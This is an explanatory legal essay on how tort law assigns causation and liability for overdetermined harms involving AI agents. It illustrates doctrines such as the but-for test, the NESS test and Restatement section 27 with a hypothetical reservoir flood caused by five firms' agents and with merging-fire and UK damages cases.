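# Assigning responsibility for AI-caused harm when the harm was overdetermined

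## What is an overdetermined harm, and why does the usual test of causation fail on it?

A harm is overdetermined when it had more causes than were needed to produce it. Under the ordinary legal test of causation, everyone who contributed can then defend themselves by truthfully saying that the harm would have happened without them. This is an old problem in tort law, the body of rules under which people recover money for wrongful injuries. It now matters for artificial intelligence (AI), where a single injury may involve the company that built a system, the company that deployed it, the person who instructed it, and other systems doing the same thing at the same time. Regulation of the most advanced AI systems is thin, and Ramakrishnan argues in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) that until this changes, ordinary tort law will largely govern the companies that build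 them.

### What a victim has to prove

Most of the relevant claims are for negligence. The Congressional Research Service's *Introduction to Tort Law* (2023) lists four things the victim must ordinarily show: the defendant owed the victim a duty of care, as a motorist does to pedestrians; the defendant breached that duty, for instance by looking at a phone while driving; the victim suffered an injury that courts recognise (physical injury and property damage usually count, but lost revenue often does not); and the breach caused the injury. Sellers of defective products can be liable without being careless, but the victim must still show that the defect caused the damage. Carelessness that causes no harm does not create liability in tort. In an example from Open Casebook's *Causation*, a driver who speeds through a pedestrian light is not liable for an unrelated accident that happens there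 a few minutes later.

Causation has two parts. The first, factual cause, concerns whether the defendant's conduct contributed to the harm. The second, scope of liability, which many lawyers still call proximate cause, limits which consequences of wrongful conduct a defendant must answer for. Courts usually set that limit by what a reasonable person could have foreseen. This test is hard to apply to AI because a developer cannot predict which particular falsehood a model will produce, and a user cannot predict how an AI system will carry out a loosely worded task. *Acting with AI* (2026) gives weight to the reply that such failures are foreseeable as a class, but concludes that this establishes only that somebody owed some duty and leaves open how to divide fault among several parties.

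The measure of damages is a separate issue. Compensatory damages aim to make the victim whole, so a defendant who negligently does $3,000 of damage may owe $3,000. A defendant who argues that the harm would have happened anyway may be denying factual cause, which ends the claim if the argument succeeds. The defendant may instead concede factual cause but argue that the victim lost little, in which case success only reduces the damages.

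### The but-for test

Under the but-for test, the ordinary test of factual cause, conduct caused a harm if the harm would not have occurred without it. The American Law Institute's *Restatement of the Law Third, Torts*, a summary of American law that courts consult but need not follow, adopts this test as the general standard. The test also works when a harm needed several causes together. If a fire needed both a faulty heater and an employee who left it on overnight, both count as causes.

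Applying the test means comparing what happened with an imagined alternative, the baseline, and the result can depend heavily on which baseline is chosen. Fischer (1992), in *Causation in Fact in Omission Cases*, uses the example of a railway that runs a steam locomotive without a spark arrester and sets fire to the land beside the track. If the complaint is about the missing arrester, the baseline is the same locomotive on the same day with an arrester fitted, rather than no locomotive at all, because most courts require the careless aspect of the conduct to have made the difference. Whether an arrester would have prevented the fire is easy to answer if it stops 99.9% of sparks, but hard if it stops only 70%. Similarly, the baseline for a chatbot released without some safeguard is the same chatbot with the safeguard, so applying the test requires an estimate of how often the safeguard works.

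The UK Supreme Court observed in *Financial Conduct Authority v Arch Insurance (UK) Ltd* (2021) that the main weakness of the but-for test is that it counts far too many things as causes. For example, a ship would not have sunk with its cargo if no one had decided to build it, so the test counts that decision as a cause of the loss. Courts can exclude such causes through limits such as scope of liability. Those limits don't help when the test excludes something that plainly was a cause, because a court doesn't reach the question of scope if the claim fails on factual causation.

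### Four structures that defeat it

The simplest failure involves duplicative causes, which operate together and would each have been enough alone. Two hunters fire at the same moment and hit a hiker behind some bushes, and the medical evidence is that either bullet would have killed instantly. Take away one shot and the hiker still dies of the other. By the but-for test neither hunter caused the death, a result the UK Supreme Court called "manifestly not consistent with common-sense principles". (American courts met the same pattern a century ago, in cases about two fires that merged.)

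Threshold causes together produce an outcome that fewer of them could have produced, and none of them is necessary or sufficient alone. For example, 20 people push a bus over a cliff when 13 or 14 could have done it. The court took this example from the legal scholar Jane Stapleton because the case before it was similar. Businesses had bought insurance against disease within, typically, 25 miles of their premises, and the insurers objected that the government would have ordered the 2020 lockdown even if the area around any one business had been free of Covid-19. The judges agreed that it probably would have, but still held that every case of the disease was an equal cause of the national measures. They were interpreting insurance contracts, where nobody's fault is in question, and said that the answer depends on the context, so the decision does not settle what a careless defendant owes in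 tort.

A preempted cause would have produced the harm but did not, because another cause produced it first. In a case that Fischer sketches, one person's fire burns down a house and kills the owner, and three days later a second person's fire sweeps over the same ground, where it would have done the same. The first fire killed the owner, but the owner would have died within the week anyway. The but-for test can still identify the first fire as the cause if the harm is described more precisely, as a death on Monday rather than Thursday. That doesn't help with the owner's earnings after the third day, which would have been lost with or without the first fire. The second fire killed nobody, so if both fire-setters may rely on the but-for test, the family recovers only three days' wages.

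A double omission is a pair of failures to act in which correcting either one alone would not have prevented the harm. For example, a rental company fails to repair a car's brakes, and the driver hits a pedestrian without pressing the brake pedal. Repairing the brakes alone would not have prevented the collision because the driver never used them, and pressing the pedal alone would not have prevented it because the brakes didn't work. Fischer thinks this structure is common and hard to spot, especially in lawsuits about warnings, where the manufacturer leaves an instruction off the label and the buyer never reads the label.

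The brakes example comes from a real Alabama case that lawyers have often misreported. Fischer describes the court as excusing the rental company because its negligence made no difference. The Supreme Court of Alabama's opinion in *Saunders System Birmingham Co. v. Adams* (1928) is less clear. The judges found the evidence about the brakes in "irreconcilable conflict" and sent the case back because the trial judge had refused jury instructions that the company was entitled to, given evidence that the driver never tried to brake. Wright (2025), in *Rethinking the Saunders braking case*, acknowledges having misdescribed the case too. On the hypothetical, Wright argues that if the brakes were defective, braking had already failed before the driver did anything, and nobody can cause the failure of a process that has already failed. So the company caused the injury and the driver did not. This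 view uses timing to choose between the two causes, but it means that a driver who never touched the pedal did not cause the injury.

All four structures differ from the case in which a single cause produced the harm and nobody knows which. Halpern (2018), in *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame*, imagines a firing squad of ten in which one rifle holds live ammunition, the rest hold blanks, and the marksmen do not know whose is whose. The but-for cause is the marksman with the live ammunition, but there is no evidence to show who that was. The American Law Institute deals with such cases by shifting the burden of proof. If the victim sues everyone whose wrongful conduct created the risk, and proves that at least one of them did the harm but cannot reasonably prove which, each defendant must disprove causation. Much of the worry about AI and causation is also about missing evidence. *Human Attribution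 of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026), for example, notes how hard it is to establish a but-for cause in supply chains with many actors. Better records would ease that difficulty, but they would not help with an overdetermined harm, because a complete record would only confirm that each defendant's contribution was unnecessary.

### Agents, and the people who answer for them

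An AI agent is an AI system that forms plans and carries them out by running software, sending messages or operating equipment, whereas a simple chatbot only replies. The developer builds the system, the deployer puts it to work for others, and the user gives it instructions. One company can fill more than one of these roles. *Operational Agency* (2026) proposes judging the developer on what the system was like when it went into service, and the user on what they then did with a system of that kind.

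The agent is not a defendant because it has no legal personality. It also has no money, so a judgment against it would compensate nobody. When an employee commits a tort on the job, the victim can sue both the employer and the employee, but when an AI agent causes the harm, there is no equivalent of the employee to sue. Some scholars would change this. *How to Count AIs* (2026) suggests that the law may eventually have to require people to deploy capable agents through limited-liability entities called "A-corps", though human owners could still be liable in many cases where they could have prevented the harm. Laypeople also seem to hold people responsible. In the experiments of *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, participants assigned more causality and blame to a human than to an AI system even when both had made the same decision. This may matter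 in court because decisions about legal causation often rely on common sense.

Tracing the harm past the agent to its developer adds a step to the causal question. The victim has to connect the developer's carelessness to the agent's action, and that action to the harm. The developer can therefore say "it would have happened anyway" by arguing either that a carefully built agent would have done the same thing or that the harm would have come about whatever the agent did.

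### Five agents and a valve

The example used throughout is invented. Five firms each supply one AI agent to help run a reservoir. The agents vote simultaneously on whether to open a valve, without seeing one another's votes, and it opens if at least three vote to open it. One night all five do, and the flood does $10 million of damage to the town below. Each firm had carelessly skipped a check that would have revealed its agent's tendency to misread a faulty water gauge. If a firm had done the check, its agent would have voted to keep the valve shut. The reservoir's operator took every reasonable precaution, so if anyone should pay for the damage, the firms should.

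If the first firm had done the check, the vote would have been four to one, the valve would still have opened, and the town would have suffered the same $10 million of damage. The same is true of each of the other four firms. Under the but-for test, therefore, no firm caused the flood, and the town recovers nothing.

A single vote passes the test only when the votes to open exactly equal the number required. If three agents had voted to open and two against, each of the three firms behind the majority would have been a but-for cause. If the other two firms are careless too, none of the five is a but-for cause, and the first three escape liability. Open Casebook warns against this perverse result, in which "a surfeit of negligence" leaves no one liable.

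Taken as a group, the five firms pass the but-for test, because the valve would have stayed shut without their combined carelessness. But courts ordinarily apply the test to one defendant at a time. Halpern finds the same structure in an election won 11–0, where no voter is decisive until five others change sides, a count that can be turned into a degree of responsibility. The closest legal example is another of Stapleton's, in which a company's directors vote unanimously to sell a dangerous product when a majority would have been enough. The UK Supreme Court thought it reasonable to regard each director's vote as a cause, and any replacement for the but-for test has to give the same result or come with an explanation of why it doesn't. One such replacement is the NESS test, under which something is a cause if it was a necessary element of some set of actual conditions sufficient for the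 harm.

### Why AI systems make these structures likely

In *Audita*, a proposal for auditing groups of AI agents and robots, Du and Chen (2026) argue that harmful outcomes in such groups are routinely overdetermined, preempted or due to an omission. They add that the machine vendor, the algorithm provider and the factory operator each have reason to blame the others. Their test cases draw on the structure of public robot accidents, so the patterns are realistic, but the cases don't show how common they are. There are still reasons to expect these patterns.

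One is that agents built on copies of the same model tend to make the same mistakes. If each of the valve's five agents independently votes to open it wrongly 10% of the time, three or more do so in about 0.86% of votes. Roughly 95% of those are three-to-two majorities, which the but-for test handles correctly. If the agents always err together, the valve wrongly opens 10% of the time, always by a five-to-zero vote. Correlated errors therefore make the flood more likely and make it nearly certain that no firm will count as a cause under the test.

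Shared suppliers have the same effect. A handful of companies dominate frontier AI development, as Ramakrishnan notes, and several of them work closely with a small group of cloud-computing providers. But the but-for test can work again when it is applied to a common supplier. If all five firms had licensed one flawed model, correcting that model would have changed all five votes, so its developer would be a but-for cause of the whole flood even though none of the five firms was. The developer's carelessness would still have to be proved.

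Human oversight can produce double omissions. Suppose an agent fails to flag a dangerous command, and the employee assigned to review its work approves everything without reading it. The developer can argue that nobody would have seen a warning, and the deployer can argue that there was no warning to see. The same problem arises when a product's label lacks a warning and the user never reads the label. Deployers who add a reviewer as a safeguard may be creating the conditions for this problem.

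Competition between AI companies raises the problem of preemption. When several companies offer similar systems, a developer whose system helped someone do harm can argue that, if it had refused, the person would have got the same help from a rival system within minutes. The rival system resembles the second fire, except that the fire was actually burning and did arrive, whereas the rival system did nothing and the defendant only claims that it would have helped.

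## How does tort law treat causes that were not needed for the harm?

Courts have mostly refused to excuse a careless defendant just because something else would have caused the same damage at the same moment, but they disagree about which causes this covers. A narrow rule covers only causes that were enough by themselves to produce the harm, such as a bullet or a fire. A wider rule also covers causes that were not enough by themselves, such as one vote among five. The town below the reservoir would have to rely on the wider rule.

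### The merging fires

American law on this question developed through cases about fires started by sparks from steam locomotives. The leading case is the Minnesota Supreme Court's *Anderson v. Minneapolis, St. Paul & Sault Ste. Marie Railway Co* (1920). A landowner claimed that one of the railway's engines set fire to a bog in August 1918, and that the fire smouldered until 12 October, when it flared up and burned his property. Shortly afterwards, one of the great fires that crossed northeastern Minnesota that day reached the same land. The railway blamed other fires of unknown origin that the wind was driving in from the west and northwest.

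According to CaseBriefsCo's *Anderson v. Minneapolis St.P. & S.St. M. R.R. Co*, the trial judge told the jurors that if they found the fires had mingled, the railway was liable provided its own fire was "a material or substantial element" in the damage. The jury awarded $2,162.83, and the Supreme Court upheld the award. It held that a railway cannot escape liability by showing that its fire united with another "of no responsible origin" if the railway's fire was a material element in the destruction.

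The Petrie-Flom Center's *Judicial Opinions* (2022) says the case has stood for generations for the proposition that a wrongdoer can be liable even though another cause would have been enough to produce the harm. The facts fit that proposition loosely. By the landowner's own account, the bog fire reached his land first, so the fires had not merged. He also offered evidence that the railway's engines had started the fires to the west, which would have made the railway liable for all the fires. A Minnesota statute made railways pay for fires set by their engines even if no one had been careless, so the case is weaker authority on negligence than its reputation suggests.

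In *Kingston v. Chicago & Nw. Ry. Co.* (1927), the Wisconsin Supreme Court considered two fires that merged and destroyed the plaintiff's property. Sparks from the railway's locomotive had started one to the northeast, and the other came from the northwest and was of unknown origin. They met 940 feet north of the property, and either would have burned it down without the other. The court made the railway pay for the whole loss. Justice Owen reasoned that nobody could divide the damage between the fires, and that if each of two wrongdoers could use the other's wrong as a defense, both would escape liability at the expense of an innocent person. In 1898 the same court had held a railway not liable on very similar facts because the other fire had no known responsible origin. Owen declined to follow that decision because it would make "a wrongdoer a favorite of the law".

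### When the other cause is nobody's fault

Owen's point about two wrongdoers escaping liability does not apply if lightning started the other fire. The judges recognised this and said they were not disposed to criticise a doctrine that excuses a wrongdoer whose fire unites with a natural one. They were also willing to consider the same excuse when a huge forest fire absorbs a small fire. But they put the burden of proof on the railway, which had offered no evidence that the northwest fire was natural. That fire was small and only a day old, and the court thought it "morally certain" that a person had set it. The court therefore did not need its remarks about lightning to decide the case, and later courts need not follow them.

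They still conflict with *Anderson*, where the railway was liable even if no one was responsible for the other fire. The American Law Institute has sided with *Anderson*. Its second Restatement, from 1965, expressly covered a force that was "not because of any misconduct" by the defendant, and the Petrie-Flom Center says the current version adopts the *Anderson* approach.

The case for excusing the railway rests on the purpose of damages. If a fire started by lightning was about to burn the property, the owner would have lost it even if everyone had behaved perfectly, so a payment from the railway leaves the owner better off than if no one had been careless. The case against is that the railway's fire did burn the property, and the railway was exactly as careless as it would have been if a camper had set the other fire. The disagreement seems to be more about what a victim should get back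 than about causation, because the two fires have the same physical effect whoever or whatever lit them. It recurs when a defendant asks for reduced damages because the loss was coming anyway.

A carefully built AI agent that still makes a mistake is the counterpart of lightning. Suppose only the first of the five reservoir firms skipped its check. The other four did theirs but missed the fault, and all five agents voted to open the valve. The flood would have happened even if every firm had been careful. Under *Anderson* the first firm owes the full $10 million. Under the remarks in *Kingston* it owes nothing if it can prove that the others took proper care. A careless firm could use the *Kingston* argument here only if at least three of the votes to open came from the agents of careful firms, since with two or fewer the valve would have stayed shut had every firm been careful. The argument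 would help careless developers considerably in an industry where even careful developers often miss the same fault.

### Section 27 and the leaning car

Section 26 of the Institute's third Restatement contains the but-for test, and section 27 makes an exception to it. If each of several acts would have been a factual cause of the harm at the same time without the others, each counts as a factual cause. This exception clearly covers the merging fires and the two hunters. On its face it doesn't cover the reservoir, because no single agent's vote would have opened the valve.

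The Institute addresses that gap in comment f to section 27. In its illustration, three people independently and carelessly lean on a car parked at a mountain overlook. No one of them pushes hard enough to move it over the low kerb, but any two of them would, and with all three leaning the car rolls over the edge. Each of the three is a factual cause of its destruction, because conduct that needs help from other conduct can still fall under section 27 if it is necessary to at least one "causal set", meaning a group of conditions that together produce the harm. The reservoir has the same structure, with three out of five needed instead of two out of three.

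### The NESS test

Comment f borrows an idea that the legal philosophers Hart and Honoré had developed in *Causation in the Law*, first published in 1959. Wright extended it in a 1985 article and gave it the name NESS, for "necessary element of a sufficient set". On Wright's definition, the set must consist of actual conditions that came before the result. For the first reservoir firm, the test runs as follows:

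1. List what actually happened before the flood. All five agents voted to open the valve, the mechanism worked, the reservoir was full, and the town lay below it.
2. Pick out a set of those facts that was enough for the flood. The votes of agents one, two and three will do, together with the working mechanism, the full reservoir and the position of the town.
3. Take the first agent's vote out of that set. Two votes remain, and two votes do not open the valve, so the set is no longer sufficient.
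4. Conclude that the first agent's vote was a cause of the flood.

The set in the second step leaves out the votes of agents four and five. Leaving a fact out of the set is different from supposing that it was false, though people tend to find this step suspicious because those votes were cast. The but-for test removes the first agent's vote from the whole situation, where the other four votes are still enough for the outcome, while the NESS test removes it from a smaller set of true facts that was already enough. If the set had to contain all five votes, no single vote would be necessary to it, and the two tests would give the same answer.

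There are ten ways to choose three votes from five, and each agent's vote belongs to six of those combinations, so every vote passes the test. Because the town's complaint is about the skipped check, each firm's failure to check must also have caused its agent's vote. It did under the ordinary but-for test, since the agent would have voted to keep the valve shut if the firm had done the check. All five firms are therefore causes of the flood. If the fifth firm had been careful and its agent had voted to open the valve anyway, that vote would still be a cause, but the firm would owe nothing because it would have breached no duty.

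The word "actual" also matters because it excludes preempted causes, such as a second fire that reaches a house after the first has already destroyed it.

### The Covid-19 insurance case

The most prominent judicial treatment of threshold causes is the UK Supreme Court's 2021 decision on insurance against disease near business premises. The insurers argued mainly that a cause of any kind must pass the but-for test. The financial regulator, which brought the case for the policyholders, produced a map showing that about 20 circles with a 25-mile radius cover the whole of England. Under the insurers' argument, each insurer could say that the cases of disease outside the circle around its customer's premises were enough to bring about the lockdown. Almost no policyholder could then have recovered, although insurers had sold the cover all over the country.

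The judges agreed that the but-for test gives the right answer in the vast majority of cases, in law and in ordinary life, but denied that a cause must pass it. Courts already accepted that two events can both count as causes when neither would have been enough alone, and the judges saw no reason in principle why many causes could not combine in the same way. They used Stapleton's bus to show that the insurers' position was absurd, since it implied that nobody's push had destroyed the bus. They also had precedents from insurance, including a 1997 case in which a company director and an uninsured co-defendant had shared the same lawyers. The director's insurer had to pay for work that benefited both, even though the co-defendant would have needed the same work anyway.

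The insurer QBE made a fallback argument that a firm in the reservoir case might also try. It proposed comparing the total number of cases of disease inside the circle with the total outside, and denying cover unless the two had similar weight. The judges replied that a single lockdown had caused a single loss, which nobody could divide between the cases. They also found no basis in the policies for deciding whether half, 40% or 30% would be a large enough share. Worse, a business with the same number of local cases could gain or lose cover depending on how many people had fallen ill elsewhere.

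The court held that a policyholder needs to prove only that the government acted in response to cases of disease that included at least one within the policy's radius. Counsel for the insurers objected that a trawler with one infected sailor aboard, passing within 25 miles of the Scilly Isles, would trigger cover for every business there. The judges answered that an infected person merely passing through, without contact with residents, is not an occurrence of disease in the area as the policies meant it. They kept the very low causal threshold but narrowed what could count as an insured event.

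Some of this reasoning is general and could help someone suing in tort. The judges said that nothing "in principle or in the concept of causation" stops an event from being a cause when it was neither necessary nor sufficient by itself. Their examples included two tort cases, the directors' unanimous vote and factories that pollute the same river. They also cited an earlier House of Lords decision about aircraft that Iraq had seized from Kuwait, in which the judges had not applied the but-for test in the usual way to a series of wrongful takings.

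The decision concerned insurance contracts, to which fault was irrelevant, but arguments in tort depend mostly on fault. It is therefore good authority against a defendant who claims that causation always requires a but-for link, but much weaker authority that a careless defendant must pay. It does not bind American courts.

### The substantial factor test

For most of the last century, American courts handled causes that were not needed for the harm by asking whether the defendant's conduct was a "substantial factor" in it. *Tort Law—The Wrongful Demise of But For Causation* (Weigand 2019) traces the phrase to a 1911–12 *Harvard Law Review* article by Jeremiah Smith. Smith was writing about proximate cause, and wanted wrongdoers to answer for some consequences they could not have foreseen. He did not object to the but-for test. The American Law Institute later adopted the phrase for cases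 of merging fires. Unfortunately, it also used the phrase for negligence in general, so liability always required that the defendant's conduct be a substantial factor, and nearly always that it be a but-for cause too.

The highest court of Massachusetts abandoned the substantial-factor test in *Doull v. Foster*, with Kafker (2021) writing for the majority. A woman had gone to a medical practice three times with shortness of breath, which a nurse practitioner attributed to her asthma and allergies. In fact she had blood clots in her lungs, and she later died of a resulting disease. The jury found that the missed diagnosis was negligent but had not caused her death. A defence expert had testified that the disease was already too advanced for an earlier diagnosis to change the outcome. Her family argued that, because there were several possible causes, the judge should have asked the jury about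 substantial contributing factors instead of telling them that a defendant is not liable "if the harm would have happened anyway".

Kafker objected that the test can be both too strict and too lenient. Jurors may take "substantial" to mean important, as the state's model instruction encouraged them to do, and excuse conduct that was small but necessary for the harm. They may also be so struck by how serious the negligence was that they don't consider whether it made any difference. He also argued that because plaintiffs often allege several causes, a test reserved for such cases would displace the ordinary but-for test. By the court's count, more than two-thirds of American jurisdictions require but-for causation in most cases. Two of the five judges agreed with the result but would have kept the old test, because they thought it had worked for decades and that abandoning it would hurt people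 with good claims. The court kept the test for cases involving asbestos and other toxic substances, where a victim often cannot show which exposure caused the harm.

*Premises Liability* (2024), the Massachusetts model jury instruction, now reserves the merging-fires rule for "the rare case". The judge then tells jurors that factual causation is satisfied where there were competing causes, each "sufficient without the other" to cause the harm. That wording is a problem for the town below the reservoir, because no agent's vote was sufficient without the others. Kafker discussed causal sets only in a footnote, which calls them a "novel concept" and adds that a defendant is still a factual cause only if the harm would not have occurred but for the defendant's actions. Read literally, the footnote would defeat the town's claim, but Kafker's reason for allowing exceptions, to avoid "unjust and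 illogical results", favors the town. The town's lawyer would have to persuade a Massachusetts judge to go beyond the instruction and adopt comment f.

### California

Claimants have filed many of the suits against AI developers in California courts, which still use the substantial factor test. The state's Supreme Court said in *Mitchell v. Gonzales* (1991) that this test "subsumes" the but-for test, so a but-for cause will normally pass. California's standard civil jury instruction 430 defines a substantial factor as one that a reasonable person would consider to have contributed to the harm, and requires it to be more than remote or trivial. An optional last sentence adds that conduct is not a substantial factor if the same harm would have occurred without it. Under the accompanying notes, judges should omit that sentence when several independent causes operated at the same time and each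 would have been enough by itself to cause the harm.

The outcome for an overdetermined harm may therefore depend heavily on whether the judge includes the optional sentence. If the judge in the reservoir case includes it, each firm can show that the other four votes would have opened the valve, and the jury should find for all five firms. If the judge omits it, jurors could easily decide that one vote in five contributed more than trivially. The notes give a clear answer for merging fires but not for threshold causes like these votes, which operated together but were not sufficient individually. Defence lawyers will ask for the sentence, and the town's lawyers will have to argue that the reason for omitting it in fire cases applies equally to votes.

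### Does everyone who contributed become liable?

Weigand, who later represented the defendants in *Doull*, thinks comment f goes too far. If belonging to a causal set is enough, a court can find causation where the defendant's conduct was neither necessary nor sufficient for the harm. Weigand calls this an "unacceptable dilution" of the link that justifies making someone pay. Out of concern for individual responsibility, Weigand argues that people engaged in useful activities also have an interest in security, and that without a firm causation requirement a trial may become a general comparison of everyone's conduct. Weigand would handle the difficult cases through rules on acting in concert or through narrow exceptions with rigorous criteria.

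Concerted action does not fit the reservoir case well, because the five agents voted without seeing one another's votes and each firm skipped its own check for its own reasons. A court could perhaps treat joining a shared voting scheme as acting together, but that would make careful firms liable for careless ones, which is hard to reconcile with individual responsibility. The principle that nobody should pay for harm they didn't cause does not settle whether these firms are liable, because it is disputed whether they caused the flood.

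The worry about trivial contributions is stronger. Under the NESS test, someone who adds a teaspoon of water to a flooding river is a cause of the flood, because some collection of water that includes the teaspoon was just enough to cause it. The Institute accepts this result and addresses it at the next stage, scope of liability. Under section 36 of the Restatement, harm falls outside a defendant's scope of liability if the defendant made only a trivial contribution to a causal set. Kafker relied on the same provision as a more straightforward way to excuse such people than asking jurors whether a contribution was substantial.

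Wright defends separating the question of causation from the question of responsibility. In a passage that the UK Supreme Court quotes, Wright imagines a million people who each add a teaspoonful to a flood. If no teaspoonful is a cause, the destruction becomes an "unexplained, non-caused miracle". On this view each teaspoonful did contribute, and people who feel that it did not are really judging that the person who added it should not be held responsible. The UK judges disagreed with Wright insofar as this makes causation purely a question of fact. They thought that whether one of very many events counts as a cause always depends on why someone is asking. Either approach lets a court excuse a person who added a teaspoonful, but Wright's seems more useful for tort because it makes the court say openly that it is doing so as a matter of responsibility.

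Neither approach defines how small a contribution must be to count as trivial, and size can be a misleading measure. Suppose three agents hold 49, 49 and 2 votes out of 100, and a system acts whenever more than 50 votes are in favour. Any two agents can carry the decision, so the agent with 2 votes has as much power as each of the others. A court that applied section 36 to such a system would have to consider what a contribution could do in combination with the rest.

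### What counts as "sufficient"

Halpern objects that the NESS test's definition leaves "sufficient" undefined. Suppose that a siren at the reservoir sounds if and only if three or more agents vote to open the valve. Once the siren has sounded, a working valve and a full reservoir guarantee a flood. If "sufficient" only means that the facts in the set guarantee the result, the siren is a necessary element of a sufficient set, and the test wrongly counts it as a cause of the flood.

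Wright answers that the set must be causally sufficient, meaning that its members must be the conditions that bring about the result under some causal law. The siren is not part of the process that opens the valve, so it does not belong in the set. The test cannot discover causes from scratch, because a judge needs a prior account of what causes what to apply it. Halpern's own method makes that account explicit in equations for how each event depends on the others, so people who disagree about a cause can see which equation they disagree about.

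The account is easy to give for the reservoir because the rule that three votes open the valve is written into the system. It would be much harder to give if the five agents sent their recommendations to a sixth AI model, which read them and decided what to do. No rule would then state how many recommendations were enough. To prove that three had been sufficient, someone would have to run the sixth model again with only those three, probably many times, since it might not decide the same way twice.

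## When does "it would have happened anyway" succeed as a defence?

A defendant who says that the harm would have happened anyway may be making any of four claims, and the surplus votes at the reservoir illustrate only one of them. A reservoir firm might claim that:

- something else was causing the flood at the same moment and was enough to cause it (the other agents' votes);
- something else would have caused the same loss later (a storm that would have burst the dam the following week);
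- the victim was already about to suffer the loss (the houses were on fire when the water reached them);
- the precaution that the firm skipped would have been useless (the check would have missed the fault).

Courts mostly reject the defence that other causes operating at the same moment would have produced the harm anyway. Other versions of the defence succeed more often, though they may only reduce the damages the defendant owes.

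### Another cause at the same moment

In cases like the merging fires, the main uncertainty is what happens when the other cause was innocent. According to Fischer, the weight of modern authority is against excusing the defendant. Fischer's examples include a 1985 decision in which Montana's highest court held a doctor liable for malpractice even though the patient's diseased arteries would have led to the same amputation. Wright (2001), in *Once More into the Bramble Bush*, argues instead that courts generally excuse a defendant who proves that innocent causes would have produced the injury anyway, and that the same principle applies when the causes operate together. A defendant can therefore argue that an innocent cause was enough to produce the harm, but a court may reject the defence.

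### A later cause

In 1964 a car hit Mr Baker, leaving him with a stiff ankle and a reduced ability to earn. In 1967, before his case came to trial, he was shot in the same leg during an attempted robbery at his work, and surgeons had to amputate it. In *Baker v Willoughby* (1969), the driver argued before the House of Lords that he owed nothing for the period after the shooting, because the amputated leg could no longer disable Mr Baker.

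The House of Lords, then the UK's highest court, rejected this argument. Lord Reid reasoned that damages compensate people for what they can no longer do, rather than for the physical injury itself. Baker's ability to move and earn was already reduced before the shooting and remained so afterwards, so his disability had two causes.

Lord Pearson called the driver's argument "formidable" but thought it led to "manifest injustice". To illustrate his point with invented numbers, suppose Baker could earn £20 a week before the car hit him, £15 afterwards and £10 after the shooting. The robbers would owe only the difference between £15 and £10, because they had shot a man who was already lame. If the driver's liability stopped at the shooting, Baker would be £10 a week worse off because of two wrongs but could claim only £5. The Court of Appeal had tried to make up the shortfall by making the robbers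 pay for reducing Baker's claim against the driver. Lord Pearson doubted that the law allowed such a claim, and pointed out that the robbers might be penniless or never found. The driver had to pay £1,200 for the injury, which was the full £1,600 less a quarter for Baker's own carelessness.

Twelve years later the same court reached the opposite result in a case involving a disease. Mr Jobling slipped at work in January 1973 and hurt his back, and by 1976 he was fit only for sedentary work. That year he developed a disease of the spinal cord, and by the end of the year he could not work at all. The trial judge awarded him £6,825 for the earnings he lost from then on, half of the £13,650 at stake, because the accident had halved his earning capacity. In *Jobling v Associated Dairies Ltd* (1981), the House of Lords agreed with the Court of Appeal that he should not have the money, because the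 disease would have stopped him working anyway.

Lord Wilberforce relied, without much enthusiasm, on the vicissitudes argument. When judges estimate someone's future earnings, they make a deduction for ordinary misfortunes such as illness. If one has happened by the time of the trial, the judge should take account of what actually happened instead of estimating. Lord Wilberforce saw that this argument was partly circular, because a deduction for possible illness is fair only if actual illness ought to count, which was the point in dispute. He also doubted that Lord Reid's theory of two causes worked outside the facts of *Baker*, and despaired of finding a rule that would be fair in every case.

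Wright gives a more satisfying explanation of why the two cases had different outcomes. The later cause was innocent in Jobling's case and wrongful in Baker's. Without any wrongdoing, Jobling would still have been unable to work after 1976, whereas Baker would have had two sound legs. Wrongdoing therefore left both men worse off, but Jobling only until the disease would have disabled him anyway. Wright treats this as an issue about damages, because in each case the first injury plainly caused the original disability.

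The difference can greatly affect damages. Suppose the reservoir flood closes a mill for a year, costing it $10,000 a month in profits, and an earthquake three months later would have closed it for the rest of that year. Under the reasoning in *Jobling*, the firms owe $30,000. Now suppose that, instead of the earthquake, a gas company carelessly causes an explosion that would have closed the mill for the same period. Under the reasoning in *Baker*, the firms owe $120,000, because the gas company can say that the mill was already shut.

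Lord Wilberforce had a practical objection to making the defence depend on whether the later event was someone's fault, as an Alberta court had done in 1978. A judge would struggle to decide that when the person responsible is not in court. It would be harder still if the later event were a failure of another company's AI agent, since deciding whether that company had been careless might take a separate trial. Putting the burden of proof on the defendant, as the Wisconsin court did with the unexplained fire in *Kingston*, would at least stop the victim from losing because nobody knows whether anyone was at fault. Wilberforce also noted that Baker might have collected from a public fund for victims of crime, in which case the award would have paid him twice.

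LawTeacher's *Jobling v Associated Dairies*, a student guide updated in March 2026, reports that the decision is still good law in England and Wales, and that *Baker* applies only where the later event was itself a tort. A claimant's own crime is not treated like a later tort. In *Gray v Thames Trains Ltd and another* (2009), a man with post-traumatic stress disorder from a rail crash killed a pedestrian, and a criminal court ordered his detention in hospital. He argued that the crash had destroyed his earning capacity before the killing, so the rail companies should keep paying for lost earnings while he was detained. The Court of Appeal accepted this argument, but the House of Lords rejected it, largely because public policy prevents people from recovering damages for the consequences of their own crimes.

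### A victim who was already doomed

Sometimes the victim is already about to suffer the loss before the defendant does anything. Boys in Berlin, New Hampshire, used to climb the girders of a bridge and dive into the river. One of them, aged 14, was sitting on a girder about nineteen feet above the bridge floor when he lost his balance and grabbed an electric wire. The wires normally carried no current in the daytime, but this one was live, and the shock killed him.

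In *Dillon v. Twin State Gas & Elec. Co* (New Hampshire Supreme Court, 1932), the electricity company argued that it owed no duty of care to a boy who had no right to be on the bridge. The judges disagreed and refused to decide the case in the company's favour without a jury. There was evidence that the company's foreman had complained to the city marshal about boys playing on the bridge, so a jury could conclude that the company knew about the danger.

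That left the problem of what the boy had lost, given that he was already falling. Casebriefs' *Dillon v. Twin State Gas & Elec. Co* summarises the ruling as leaving the jury to decide whether any damages are available at all. The jury had to imagine the same fall with a dead wire:

- If the boy would have fallen to his death, the company owed nothing for the loss of his future, though it might owe something for conscious suffering from the shock.
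- If he would have survived with serious injuries, the company owed the value of the life and earnings of someone with those injuries.
- If he would have recovered his balance, the ordinary measure applied.

Nobody doubted that the current had killed the boy. The company argued about how much it had taken from him, and it could win outright only if it had taken nothing. That outcome is rather uncomfortable, since a company that carelessly electrocutes a child may pay nothing because he was about to die. But paying for a full working life would compensate his family for decades of earnings they were never going to receive.

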